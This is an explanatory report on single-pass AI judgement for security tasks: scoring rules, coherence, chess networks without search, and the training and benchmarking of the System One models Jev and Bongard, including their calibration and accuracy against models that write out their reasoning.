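Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, then for an event with a 30% chance, stating 30% would have an expected penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for stating zero. A developer who trained a model with this rule would teach it to turn every probability below a half into zero.

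The logarithmic penalty used in amortised inference is also proper, but its results can differ greatly from the Brier score's when threats are rare. The detector on the invented network flagged 1,089 connections, including 90 of the 100 attacks. Suppose it gives each flagged connection an 8.3% probability of being an attack and each of the others 0.01%, which matches the actual shares of attacks. Its Brier score is then only 7% better than that of the program that always states the base rate, while its average logarithmic penalty is 48% better. A buyer who saw only the Brier scores might think the detector barely improved on the base rate.

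### Coherence

A model should also give compatible answers to related questions about the same case. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. These probabilities are incoherent because exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

Suppose someone treats the model's probabilities as fair prices for bets. They pay $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and $0.60 for one that returns $1 if it is false. They have spent $1.30 and will receive $1 either way, so they lose $0.30.

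Incoherence also worsens the Brier score. If the claim is true, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.36, which add up to 0.45. If it is false, the total is 0.65. Subtracting 0.15 from both forecasts gives 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The totals are then 0.405 and 0.605, so the coherent forecasts score better in both cases.

A security program can make the same kind of mistake without placing a bet. If it accepts any statement with a probability above one half, and "this is an attack" and "this is not an attack" both meet that threshold, it will accept both. The wording of the question would then decide whether it blocks the connection. System One models are open to this problem because they answer each question separately. The probabilities within one answer add up to 1, but the calculation doesn't force the answers to different questions to agree. According to Li and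 colleagues, TypeSafe AI doesn't guarantee that its model's answers will agree.

Unlike calibration, coherence can be tested without knowing which cases were threats. This is an advantage in security, where the answers may arrive months later or never. However, coherent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that gave every attack a 1% probability of being an attack and a 99% probability of not being one would be coherent.

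### When more thinking is worth its cost

A fast judgement may be worse than a slow one and still be the better choice. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated further computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own. In terms of losses, its value is

value = expected loss from acting now − expected loss from acting after the computation − cost of the computation.

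Suppose a fast model gives each of 1,000 connections a 20% probability of being an attack, and it is right on average, so 200 are attacks. Blocking a harmless connection costs the company $100, and letting an attack through costs $1,000. Blocking every connection would cost $80,000, and letting them all through would cost $200,000. A slower model correctly classifies 90% of the attacks and 90% of the harmless connections. If the company blocked only what this model flagged, it would lose $8,000 on 80 false alarms and $20,000 on 20 missed attacks. That is $52,000 less than blocking everything, so the slower model is worth running if it costs less than $52 per connection.

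Suppose the fast model gives 100,000 other connections a probability of 0.1% each. The slower model would flag 90 attacks and 9,990 harmless connections. Blocking the flagged connections would cost $999,000 and prevent $90,000 of damage, so the company should let all 100,000 through, whether or not the slower model flags them. The slower model's probabilities would be more accurate, but running it would be worthless because it wouldn't change what the company does.

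Psychologists use a similar idea, called resource-rational analysis, to explain why people stop thinking when they do. Dasgupta's thesis considers someone who estimates probabilities by imagining N possible explanations at random, at a cost of C each. The best N minimises

F(N) = D(N) + CN,

where D(N) is the distance between the estimate and the correct probabilities. With two possible answers, D(N) is about 1/(2N) on average once N is fairly large. If C is 0.0002, the best number is 50. If time pressure makes each explanation 25 times as costly, it falls to 10. An officer with a missile warning may therefore be right to consider fewer explanations than an analyst who has all day.

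Measuring the distance from the correct answer seems to require knowing that answer already. The thesis avoids this problem by testing only whether the next sample would reduce F, which doesn't require the exact distance. A security team can estimate the benefit from past cases in which it ran both models and later learned what had happened.

### Spam filters and single warnings

The working definition doesn't separate intuition from other trained classification, since even a simple spam filter meets it if its scores are good enough. This is useful for a security team, which can apply the same tests to a spam filter and to a model with billions of weights.

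A more serious limitation is that all the accuracy scores are averages. Suppose a model judges a million sensor readings and gives a probability of 1% to the only one that is a real missile attack. That mistake adds less than one millionth to its Brier score, so the model could have an excellent score despite misjudging the attack.

Giving the attack more weight in the score would reveal the mistake, but only if the test included an attack. A calibrated 1% also describes a group of cases, and a real warning may belong to several groups. It might have sensor readings like those of thousands of earlier false alarms but come during a political crisis, which none of them did. The officer can't learn from the model's record on those false alarms how much the crisis should change the probability.

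## How are neural networks trained to judge in a single pass?

A network that answers in a single pass has to learn everything it needs before the case arrives, because it can't search or write anything down once it has the evidence. Researchers first studied this closely in board games. There, a slow search program can supply good answers for the network to learn from, and researchers can use matches to measure how much worse the network plays without search.

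### Go and chess without search

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Part of AlphaGo was a policy network, which took in a position and, in a single pass, gave a probability for every possible move. The network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing games against versions of itself. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead rather than simply playing the most probable one. The probabilities guided which lines of play it explored, and another network estimated who was winning in the positions it reached.

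DeepMind's later program AlphaZero also trained its network on the results of its search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns in the same way. The program plays against itself, and in each position the search visits some moves more often than others. Training then shifts the policy network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the move received 60% of the visits, training raises that probability. The next search then starts from better probabilities. This is a form of amortised inference, with the search as the long calculation.

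Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They used 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, took 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 8,864 days if made one at a time.

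The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal parts and assigns a probability to each. To choose a move, a program judges each legal move with a single pass through the network, then plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

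The network can't have relied only on memorised positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The table gives ratings from a separate tournament between programs. For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column is for the policy network alone.

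| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | not tested | 2711 |

On the standard formula, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. The network is 412 points below the Stockfish that taught it, so it would score about 9% against its teacher. AlphaZero's policy network would score about 2% against the full AlphaZero. Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing different programs too closely, because they had different training and some could see the earlier moves of the game. Still, both programs in the table that played with and without search were far stronger with it.

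Larger networks got closer to Stockfish, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, while roughly doubling the size after that added only 40. A company that trains a fast detector on a slower system's verdicts should likewise expect to lose some of that system's skill.

### Several steps inside one run

A network that plays this well might recognise moves that look promising, or it might work out what will happen next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights, to find out which it does. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker version couldn't. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next. In one puzzle,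 White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on a different square.

The network holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists at every layer. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered board. The alteration affected the network's choice of move but made little difference to the weaker network. The researchers then copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered board's run into the original puzzle's run. If this changed the final answer a lot, those numbers must have held something the network needed.

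The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers at the tenth layer did enough damage, on average, to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the next most important square, leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would have cut it only to 37%.

A component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a simple formula to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

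This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. The researchers chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which studied the same network, found that learned preferences override the look-ahead. A network may therefore represent a winning line and still choose a move that more often works in positions of that type.

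A single-pass judgement may therefore involve reasoning that isn't written out, with several steps that each depend on the one before. The number of steps is limited because information goes through each of the 15 layers only once, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning starts a new run with every word. The hidden steps are also not much use as an explanation. Jenner and colleagues needed the weights and thousands of puzzles with known solutions to find them, and a company that rents a closed detector has no access to the weights.

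### Jev's three types of question

While a chess network answers only one kind of question, System One models apply single-pass judgement to questions that the user writes in ordinary language. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented the first of them, Jev, in September 2026. Diogo Almeida, one of TypeSafe AI's three founders, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods that led to ChatGPT. According to *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026), the model is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, known for the paradox that people may use more of a resource when its use becomes more efficient.

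A user sends Jev some evidence, such as a record of network traffic, and one or more questions about it. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of question. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What the user supplies | What Jev returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Up to 255 options | A probability for each option | Is this transfer a backup, a software update or a theft? |
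| Score | A scale with 2 to 10 described levels | A probability for each level, and the average level | How sensitive are the files? |
| Noul | A yes-or-no question | The probability of "yes" | Does the message ask for a password? |

For Choice and Score questions, Jev also returns a number called "confidence", which is easy to misread. For a Choice with K options, if the highest probability is p, the confidence is

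(Kp − 1) / (K − 1).

With three options and a highest probability of 60%, this comes to 0.4. It measures how far the top answer's probability is above an even split, not the chance that the answer is right. A later version, Jev 1.14, added a fourth type of question that asks for a rectangle around something in an image, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

Jev answers all the questions in a request separately and at the same time. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends asking for the kind of "gut-check" that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds. A user with a more complicated question should split it into simpler ones and combine the answers with ordinary code. For example, Jev can estimate whether a customer is asking for a refund, while the code checks whether the customer is entitled to one. The whole system still reasons in steps, which a programmer has written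 in advance.

Asking several narrow questions instead of one vague one seems to reduce false alarms. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* reports a test in which Jev helped to decide whether a computer should run a command. Splitting the question this way reduced false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%, but the test had only 130 commands, all written by hand. TypeSafe also reports that Jev doesn't count reliably, is less accurate when a question requires linking several facts, and gets worse as the amount of irrelevant material in the evidence grows. This last weakness matters in security because most of a typical log has nothing to do with any attack.

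### What TypeSafe AI hasn't published

Jev runs only on TypeSafe's computers. The company has not released Jev's weights, its training data or a full account of its design. Kourtis and Xilouris (2026) point out in *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* that only a version number identifies the model they tested.

In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) tried to work out Jev's design from the outside by sending it about 10,000 requests and measuring how its answers and response times varied with things like the length of the evidence and the order of the questions. The results suggest that Jev processes the evidence once, handles each question in its own branch and reads probabilities directly from the network's internal numbers. Hume also thinks that Jev uses only some of its weights for each input, but is least sure of this. These tests cannot show what Jev learned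 from.

Almeida says that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer that isn't on the user's list. If the list consists of "backup" and "theft", Jev can still give 95% to "backup" when a thief is copying the files.

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the ones that earned a high reward more likely. TypeSafe says it aims for calibrated probabilities, but it hasn't published the full method, and its launch evaluation doesn't settle whether the method produces them. @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速* (2026) reports that the company took the average answers of two large language models as the correct probabilities, so the evaluation measured agreement with those models rather than with actual outcomes.

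### How Bongard reads evidence and scores answers

Bongard, AgentBull's System One model, is much easier to examine because the company has released its weights and described its training. It has 7.5 billion weights and started as T5Gemma 2, a general model from Google already trained on a large amount of text. Ding and colleagues kept T5Gemma 2's structure and added a small component that scores answers.

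The first half of the model, the encoder, reads the evidence once. It interprets each word using the words before and after it, so an entry near the bottom of a log can change how it interprets an entry near the top. In a test on a smaller version, forcing the encoder to read only forwards reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 64.6%. The encoder had originally been trained to read in both directions, which somewhat biased the comparison against forward reading.

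The second half, the decoder, handles each question in a separate branch. A branch contains the question and its possible answers, and it can consult the encoded evidence but not the other branches. At the end of each possible answer i, the decoder produces a list of 2,560 numbers, hᵢ. At the end of the whole question it produces another list of the same length, g. The score of answer i is

zᵢ = w·hᵢ + (W_c hᵢ)·(W_g g) / 16.

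Here w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The first term scores the answer mostly by itself. In the second term, the weight tables W_c and W_g shorten hᵢ and g to 256 numbers each, and the formula measures how well the shortened lists match. Dividing by 16, the square root of 256, keeps this term from getting too large.

The second term is needed because the decoder reads forwards. When it reaches the end of the first answer, it hasn't seen the others yet, but g comes after all of them. The formula has to multiply by g rather than add it, for a reason that becomes clear in the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities:

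pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If "backup", "theft" and "update" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. A term that depends only on the question cancels out for the same reason, because it adds the same amount to every score.

The order of the answers can still affect the result, because each hᵢ reflects only the answers up to that point. An optional setting reduces this effect by asking the question with the answers in several orders and averaging the results. The questions can also affect each other, because the encoder in the final version reads the wording of all the questions together with the evidence, which helps it focus on what matters. Adding a question about the employee's holidays could therefore slightly change the probability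 that a login is an attack, even though the evidence is the same.

Reading the evidence only once saves a lot of time. On one professional graphics processor, a short request takes a median of 36 milliseconds. A request with 32 questions about the same evidence takes 221 milliseconds, or about 7 per question, while 32 separate requests would take 1.16 seconds. Ding and colleagues estimate that the processor can make about 400,000 judgements an hour. At that rate, it could judge the invented company's 100,000 daily connections in 15 minutes if the records were short.

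### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Bongard learned from 27 million judgements about text, tables, code, screens and images. People or other models supplied some of the correct answers, and programs calculated others exactly. A program might generate a small imaginary world, work out the answer to a question about it and then change one fact. The correct answer changed if the fact was relevant and otherwise stayed the same. Such pairs teach a model which details matter. The training used proper scoring rules and took about 51 hours on one graphics processor.

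Ding and colleagues don't report how much this stage alone improved the model. After this stage, the model got both versions right in 97.7% of pairs from a set of imaginary worlds it hadn't seen. They also compare the finished model with the original T5Gemma 2 on three public tests. On one, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 89.2% over all three stages.

The first stage left Bongard too sensitive to wording. It was right 75.7% of the time on reworded versions of questions it had not trained on, but only 44.8% of the time when a question was changed to its logical opposite. The second stage used pairs of inputs that belong together, such as a search query and the passage that answers it, or a program and its result. Training made the list g for one member of a pair resemble the list for its partner more closely than the lists for unrelated items.

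Including the unrelated items was important because their lists were already almost parallel before this stage, so only pulling partners together would have taught the model very little. The researchers first subtracted the average list, which left the differences between items, and then trained the model to match partners using those differences.

After about 23 hours of this training, accuracy was 85.9% on the reworded questions and 71.1% on logical opposites. But the second stage also included more practice on the earlier tasks and on alternative versions of questions. A short experiment that separated these factors showed that the matching changed the model's internal lists, but did not show that it improved the model's decisions. The second stage also made the model more overconfident, raising its expected calibration error on outside data from 0.12 to 0.15.

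In the third stage, Bongard learned from the consequences of actions in 29 simulated environments, including games, businesses and computer screens. For each situation, a program tried each legal action in a separate copy of the environment. It recorded how often each outcome followed, or calculated the exact probability where it could. Bongard then learned to predict these probabilities. By the end of this stage, its accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 questions from the environments had risen from 50.6% to 64.8%, and its Brier score had improved from 0.482 to 0.289.

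The model also improved on questions from elsewhere. On one internal set of 199 difficult decisions, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 73.9%. Learning from consequences may explain only part of the improvement, because this stage began with 8.5 hours of further training on questions with known answers, while the rounds in the simulated environments took 2.5 hours. Ding and colleagues also haven't directly tested how well Bongard predicts consequences in environments it has never seen, the ability a security team would need most when an attacker tries something new.

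A different kind of training can produce a model that hardly uses the question. Kourtis and Xilouris trained Laya, a smaller open model, to make decisions about a mobile phone network. When they changed the questions, it gave the answer it had learned for the original question at least 98% of the time. A detector trained only to answer "Is this an attack?" might fail in the same way if an analyst asked "Is this harmless?".

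### Why rewarding correct answers causes overconfidence

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when all the feedback is accurate. Suppose that a certain pattern of traffic turns out to be an attack 70% of the time, and a model gives "attack" a probability of q. During training, a program picks an answer at random, choosing "attack" with probability q and "harmless" with probability 1 − q. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

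0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

A q that matches the true probability of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a q of 1 earns 0.70. Raising q always increases the expected reward, so training pushes it towards 1. The model learns to choose the more likely answer every time, which is good for accuracy, but its probabilities no longer show how often it is wrong.

Ding and colleagues show that a small change fixes this. The reward becomes 1 or 0 for a correct or wrong answer, minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. If the model gives "attack" 90% and the program picks it, the reward is 0.1 when that is right and −0.9 when it is wrong. The average is

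0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.2,

so training makes "attack" less likely. At 50% the average would be +0.2, and training would make it more likely.

The full calculation must include the times when the program picks "harmless". The algorithm changes the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability in proportion to the reward. When q goes up slightly, ln q rises at a rate of 1/q, and ln(1 − q) falls at a rate of 1/(1 − q). The average push on q is therefore

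q × (0.7 − q) × 1/q − (1 − q) × (0.3 − (1 − q)) × 1/(1 − q) = 2(0.7 − q).

With the simpler reward, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever q is.

| Stated probability of "attack" | Push if only correctness counts | Push with "correct minus stated probability" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.99 | +0.4 | −0.58 |

With the new reward, q settles at 0.7, the true frequency. Gradient descent on the expected Brier score, which here is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², gives the same push, 2(0.7 − q). The same result holds for questions with more than two answers.

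The method has a catch that is easy to miss. The algorithm has to treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it works out the push. If it simply looked for the q with the highest expected reward, it would maximise

q(0.7 − q) + (1 − q)(0.3 − (1 − q)) = −0.7 + 2.4q − 2q²,

which is highest at q = 0.6. A developer who made this mistake would get a model that was systematically underconfident.

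Bongard didn't need the new reward, because its simulated environments show what happened, not just whether a chosen answer was correct. A proper scoring rule can then compare the stated probabilities with the outcome directly. This has the same average effect on the model as the reward, without the random variation that comes from picking answers. The reward is more useful when feedback is limited. For example, an analyst might tell a model that "software update" was the wrong explanation for some traffic without knowing whether the right one was a backup or a theft.

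Language models that write out their reasoning are also overconfident. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes research that traces this to a flaw in training. It also describes a method that adds a reward for calibration. TypeSafe may use a similar reward for Jev, but it hasn't said so.

Good scoring rules didn't make Bongard perfectly calibrated either, so its developers had to apply temperature scaling afterwards, with temperatures between 1.2 and 2.15. Temperatures above 1 mean that the model was overconfident on the data used to set them. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.141 to 0.030 on development data, but some of that data had also been used to set the correction, so the lower figure may be too optimistic. On a separate public test of 23,900 decisions, the error was 0.063.

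Even a perfect training method can only match the frequencies in the training data. If analysts labelled the traffic in the example as an attack 40% of the time, but it is really an attack 70% of the time, q will settle at 0.4.

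## How do single-pass judgements compare with reasoned ones?

Chess programs play much better when they can search. Written reasoning gives language models a similar chance to work through a problem, but its benefit varies a lot between tasks and sometimes disappears. The fairest test runs the same model with and without written reasoning. Nobody can run this test on a System One model, because it can't write, so most of the evidence on those models comes from comparing them with other models.

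### Intuitive errors in early language models

Early language models made some of the same hasty mistakes as people. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The rice cooker must cost $80, but OpenAI's GPT-3 answered $160, apparently by subtracting $40 from $200. GPT-3 gave the obvious wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and the right answer to 5.3%.

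GPT-3 could do the arithmetic, since it solved every puzzle of this type when the researchers removed the "more than" phrase. With the phrase left in, telling it to think step by step raised its score only to 18%. It also explained where whales have their gills, although it had the knowledge to see that they have none. Two newer models did far better. On the puzzles and 50 trick questions like the one about whales, ChatGPT was right 79.5% of the time and GPT-4 was right 97% of the time.

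Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that the newer models had improved even at answering directly. These models often wrote out a calculation first, but they stayed accurate when the researchers stopped them from doing so.

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the models' wrong answers weren't the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, in 21.7% of its responses. A list of human biases is therefore a poor guide to where a fast model will fail.

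### Turning written reasoning on and off

More recent models let users switch written reasoning on or off. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared the two settings on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. The models had little room to improve, as they already got more than 95% right, and the 3.4-point gain removed about half of the remaining errors. Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning, but its 0.2-point gain on reading comprehension was too small to distinguish from chance.

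Reasoning helped more in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sorted astronomical observations into five classes. Three large models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, gained 7 to 12 points. Reasoning made little difference in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how particular people would answer a survey. Accuracy changed by at most two points, while each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found gains of 1.0 to 3.4 points on records from Florida, but no consistent gain across states. A company can't assume that a benefit measured on one set of cases will carry over to another.

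Training to reason also seems to matter. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a version of Qwen3 trained to reason was about five points more accurate than the standard version. When Llama 3.1 was told to reason first, its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a separate test set, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%, so whether it helped depended on the questions.

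*CT0* (2026) comes closer to security work, testing two large models on 171 tasks from cybersecurity challenges. One solved 97 with extended reasoning and 96 without it, and the other solved 93 either way. However, the first model completed 17 of the 40 full challenges with reasoning and 13 without. Each model could act and respond several times within a task, so even without extended reasoning, it wasn't making a single-pass judgement.

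These results roughly fit a pattern in which reasoning helps most when an answer depends on linking several facts, and less when it depends on the general sense of a text. An analyst might therefore use a single pass to spot a threatening tone in an email, but written reasoning to work out whether a login, a holiday record and a file transfer are compatible.

### When reasoning makes judgement worse

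Psychologists had already found cases in which people made worse judgements after analysing their reasons. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 college students gave their preferences among strawberry jams. Those who had to analyse the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students did. A second study, of 243 students choosing courses, gave a similar result.

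Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like different things. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) pointed out that a changed attitude doesn't prove reflection did harm, because the new attitude might be better informed, but they still thought reflection could have bad consequences. Security judgements can be checked against a better standard than expert taste, because a connection either belongs to an attack or doesn't.

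In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reasoning makes AI models worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse. In one task, a model saw strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. People can become fairly good at this without being able to state the rules, and trying to state them can make people worse. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly, though reasoning may not explain the whole gap because these are different models. Written reasoning also lowered accuracy in recognising faces and in learning categories with exceptions. On three other tasks where deliberation hurts people, the models did no worse with reasoning, and sometimes did better.

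Later studies also found tasks on which reasoning made models less accurate. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped with puzzles about what a speaker really means but hurt on some about everyday physics, where it could lead the model to abandon a correct first answer. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that a small amount of reasoning lowered every tested model's score at spotting malicious prompts.

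*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning at first and then falls. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, because hard questions may attract longer answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has stronger evidence, since limiting the length of the reasoning reduced failures on questions about what other people believe. Models also tended to start from the listed answers and look for ways to justify them, and they did better when they had to think before comparing the options. An analyst who asks a model to explain whether a transfer is "a backup or a theft" may likewise get a fluent argument for one of the two when neither is right.

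### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran the broadest test of a System One model, sending Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10 in total. They wrote one fixed form of request for each dataset and gave Jev no solved examples. They put the same questions to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning turned off, and read the answers from the probabilities of the next word. The test therefore compares single-pass judgements from three models, and Deußer and colleagues expect that Qwen and Gemma would have been more accurate with reasoning.

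| Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| How does an everyday scene continue? | 95.5% | 94.9% | 82.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91.3% | 87.6% | 82.2% |
| Which of 77 things does a bank customer want? | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Does one text support or contradict another? (hard cases) | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
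| The same task in 18 languages, 16 of them African | 64.0% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| Which of six emotions does a message express? | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, with one tie, but only 11 of its leads were clearly larger than chance would explain. It scored higher than Gemma on all 37. It did best when judging the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language.

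Jev did much worse at close reading. It found the point where a text switched from human to machine writing only 32.2% of the time, and it solved 35.0% of a set of short mystery stories. It was also poor at deciding whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void.

Its ratings on a scale matched people's more closely for the similarity of two sentences than for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers. The rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.40 respectively, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Similarity can be judged from the two sentences alone, while judging helpfulness may require checking whether the answer is true.

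Accuracy dropped most in rare languages. On one reading test, Jev answered 97.2% of questions correctly in English but 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, and guessing would give 25%. A border agency that tested such a model on English interviews would learn little about its accuracy for the many travellers who speak other languages.

One of Jev's best results is suspicious. Although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness, Jev correctly answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions in a well-known exam collection, compared with 91.3% of the others. Qwen and Gemma both scored lower on the calculation questions. Moving the answers to different letters didn't affect Jev's score, and hiding the questions reduced it to 31.5%, so Jev hadn't just memorised letters or sets of options. Deußer and colleagues still think the most likely explanation is that Jev was trained on the questions. They haven't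 tried changing the numbers in each problem, which would be a better test. Jev's scores on other long-established English tests may also be too high.

### One decision after another

An investigation takes several steps, each of which depends on what the last one revealed. Deußer and colleagues tested how Jev handles successive decisions in five kinds of game, asking it to pick each move from a list. In blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best choice, Jev chose it 90% of the time. In household tasks described in text, such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine, it completed 35.1% of the games, compared with 54.5% for Qwen and 90.3% for a program written for the purpose. Almost 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result, even though every request included the full history.

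In another game, the player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways into a hole. The safest route often leads away from the goal, but Jev moved right or down, towards it, in all but two of 4,354 decisions. Jev reached the goal in 13.4% of games, compared with 74.8% for the best strategy and 6.6% for random moves. Most of the problem disappeared when each option stated where the move could land, which suggests that Jev could choose between known consequences but could not work them out from the rules.

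A company could use the same remedy in an investigation. Ordinary code can record which computers the team has already checked and list what each action would do, so the fast model only has to compare the options. Jev's failures don't show that written reasoning would have been enough, because neither comparison model used any.

### Setting unsure answers aside

A fast model is more useful if its confidence shows which answers to distrust. Deußer and colleagues ranked Jev's answers by confidence and kept only the top half. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on the bank customers' requests and from 73.9% to 86.9% on the hard pairs of texts. On emotions it rose from 58.5% to only 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the top half still disagreed with the dataset's labels, though some of those labels are unreliable.

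Qwen and the language model GPT-6 Sol also have this ability. Qwen was 94.5% accurate on the half of the bank requests it was most confident about, and 88.0% accurate on the equivalent half of the pairs of texts. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol. Jev gave a probability of at least 90% to its answers on 52.9% of a set of medical exam questions, and 93.4% of those answers were right. GPT-6 Sol was as accurate on a similar share of questions, chosen by its own confidence. On harder diagnostic cases, Jev gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 64.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 50% expected by chance.

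### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose between options. Its expected calibration error across 279,925 answers was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. But three large datasets supplied most of these answers. When the researchers weighted 33 datasets equally, including those with yes-or-no questions, Jev and Qwen had nearly equal errors of 0.074 and 0.075. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets with choices, and most of the overconfidence was on those where it was least accurate.

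Jev's yes-or-no probabilities had different problems. On single questions they were slightly too low, averaging 46.5% for "yes" when the answer was yes 51.8% of the time. When the researchers asked separately about many mostly rare labels, the probabilities were far too high, averaging 20.9% when only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that only a few of the labels normally apply.

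Ding and colleagues report less favourable figures for Jev. On the public test of 23,900 decisions, Jev's calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.063 for Bongard. Bongard was also more accurate, at 78.1% against 72.0%. Bongard's developers have an obvious interest in this comparison, but the two teams' measurements agree where they overlap. On the emotions dataset, Deußer and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.279 for Jev, and Ding and colleagues measured 0.277. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from the teams' choice of tasks.

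Ding and colleagues also ran both models on the same 49,291 items from 24 benchmarks. Jev led by more than three points on nine of the benchmarks. But when the models sorted support tickets by urgency, Jev's calibration error was 0.481, compared with 0.077 for Bongard. Security teams sort alerts in a similar way, so they would learn little from an average over film reviews and science questions.

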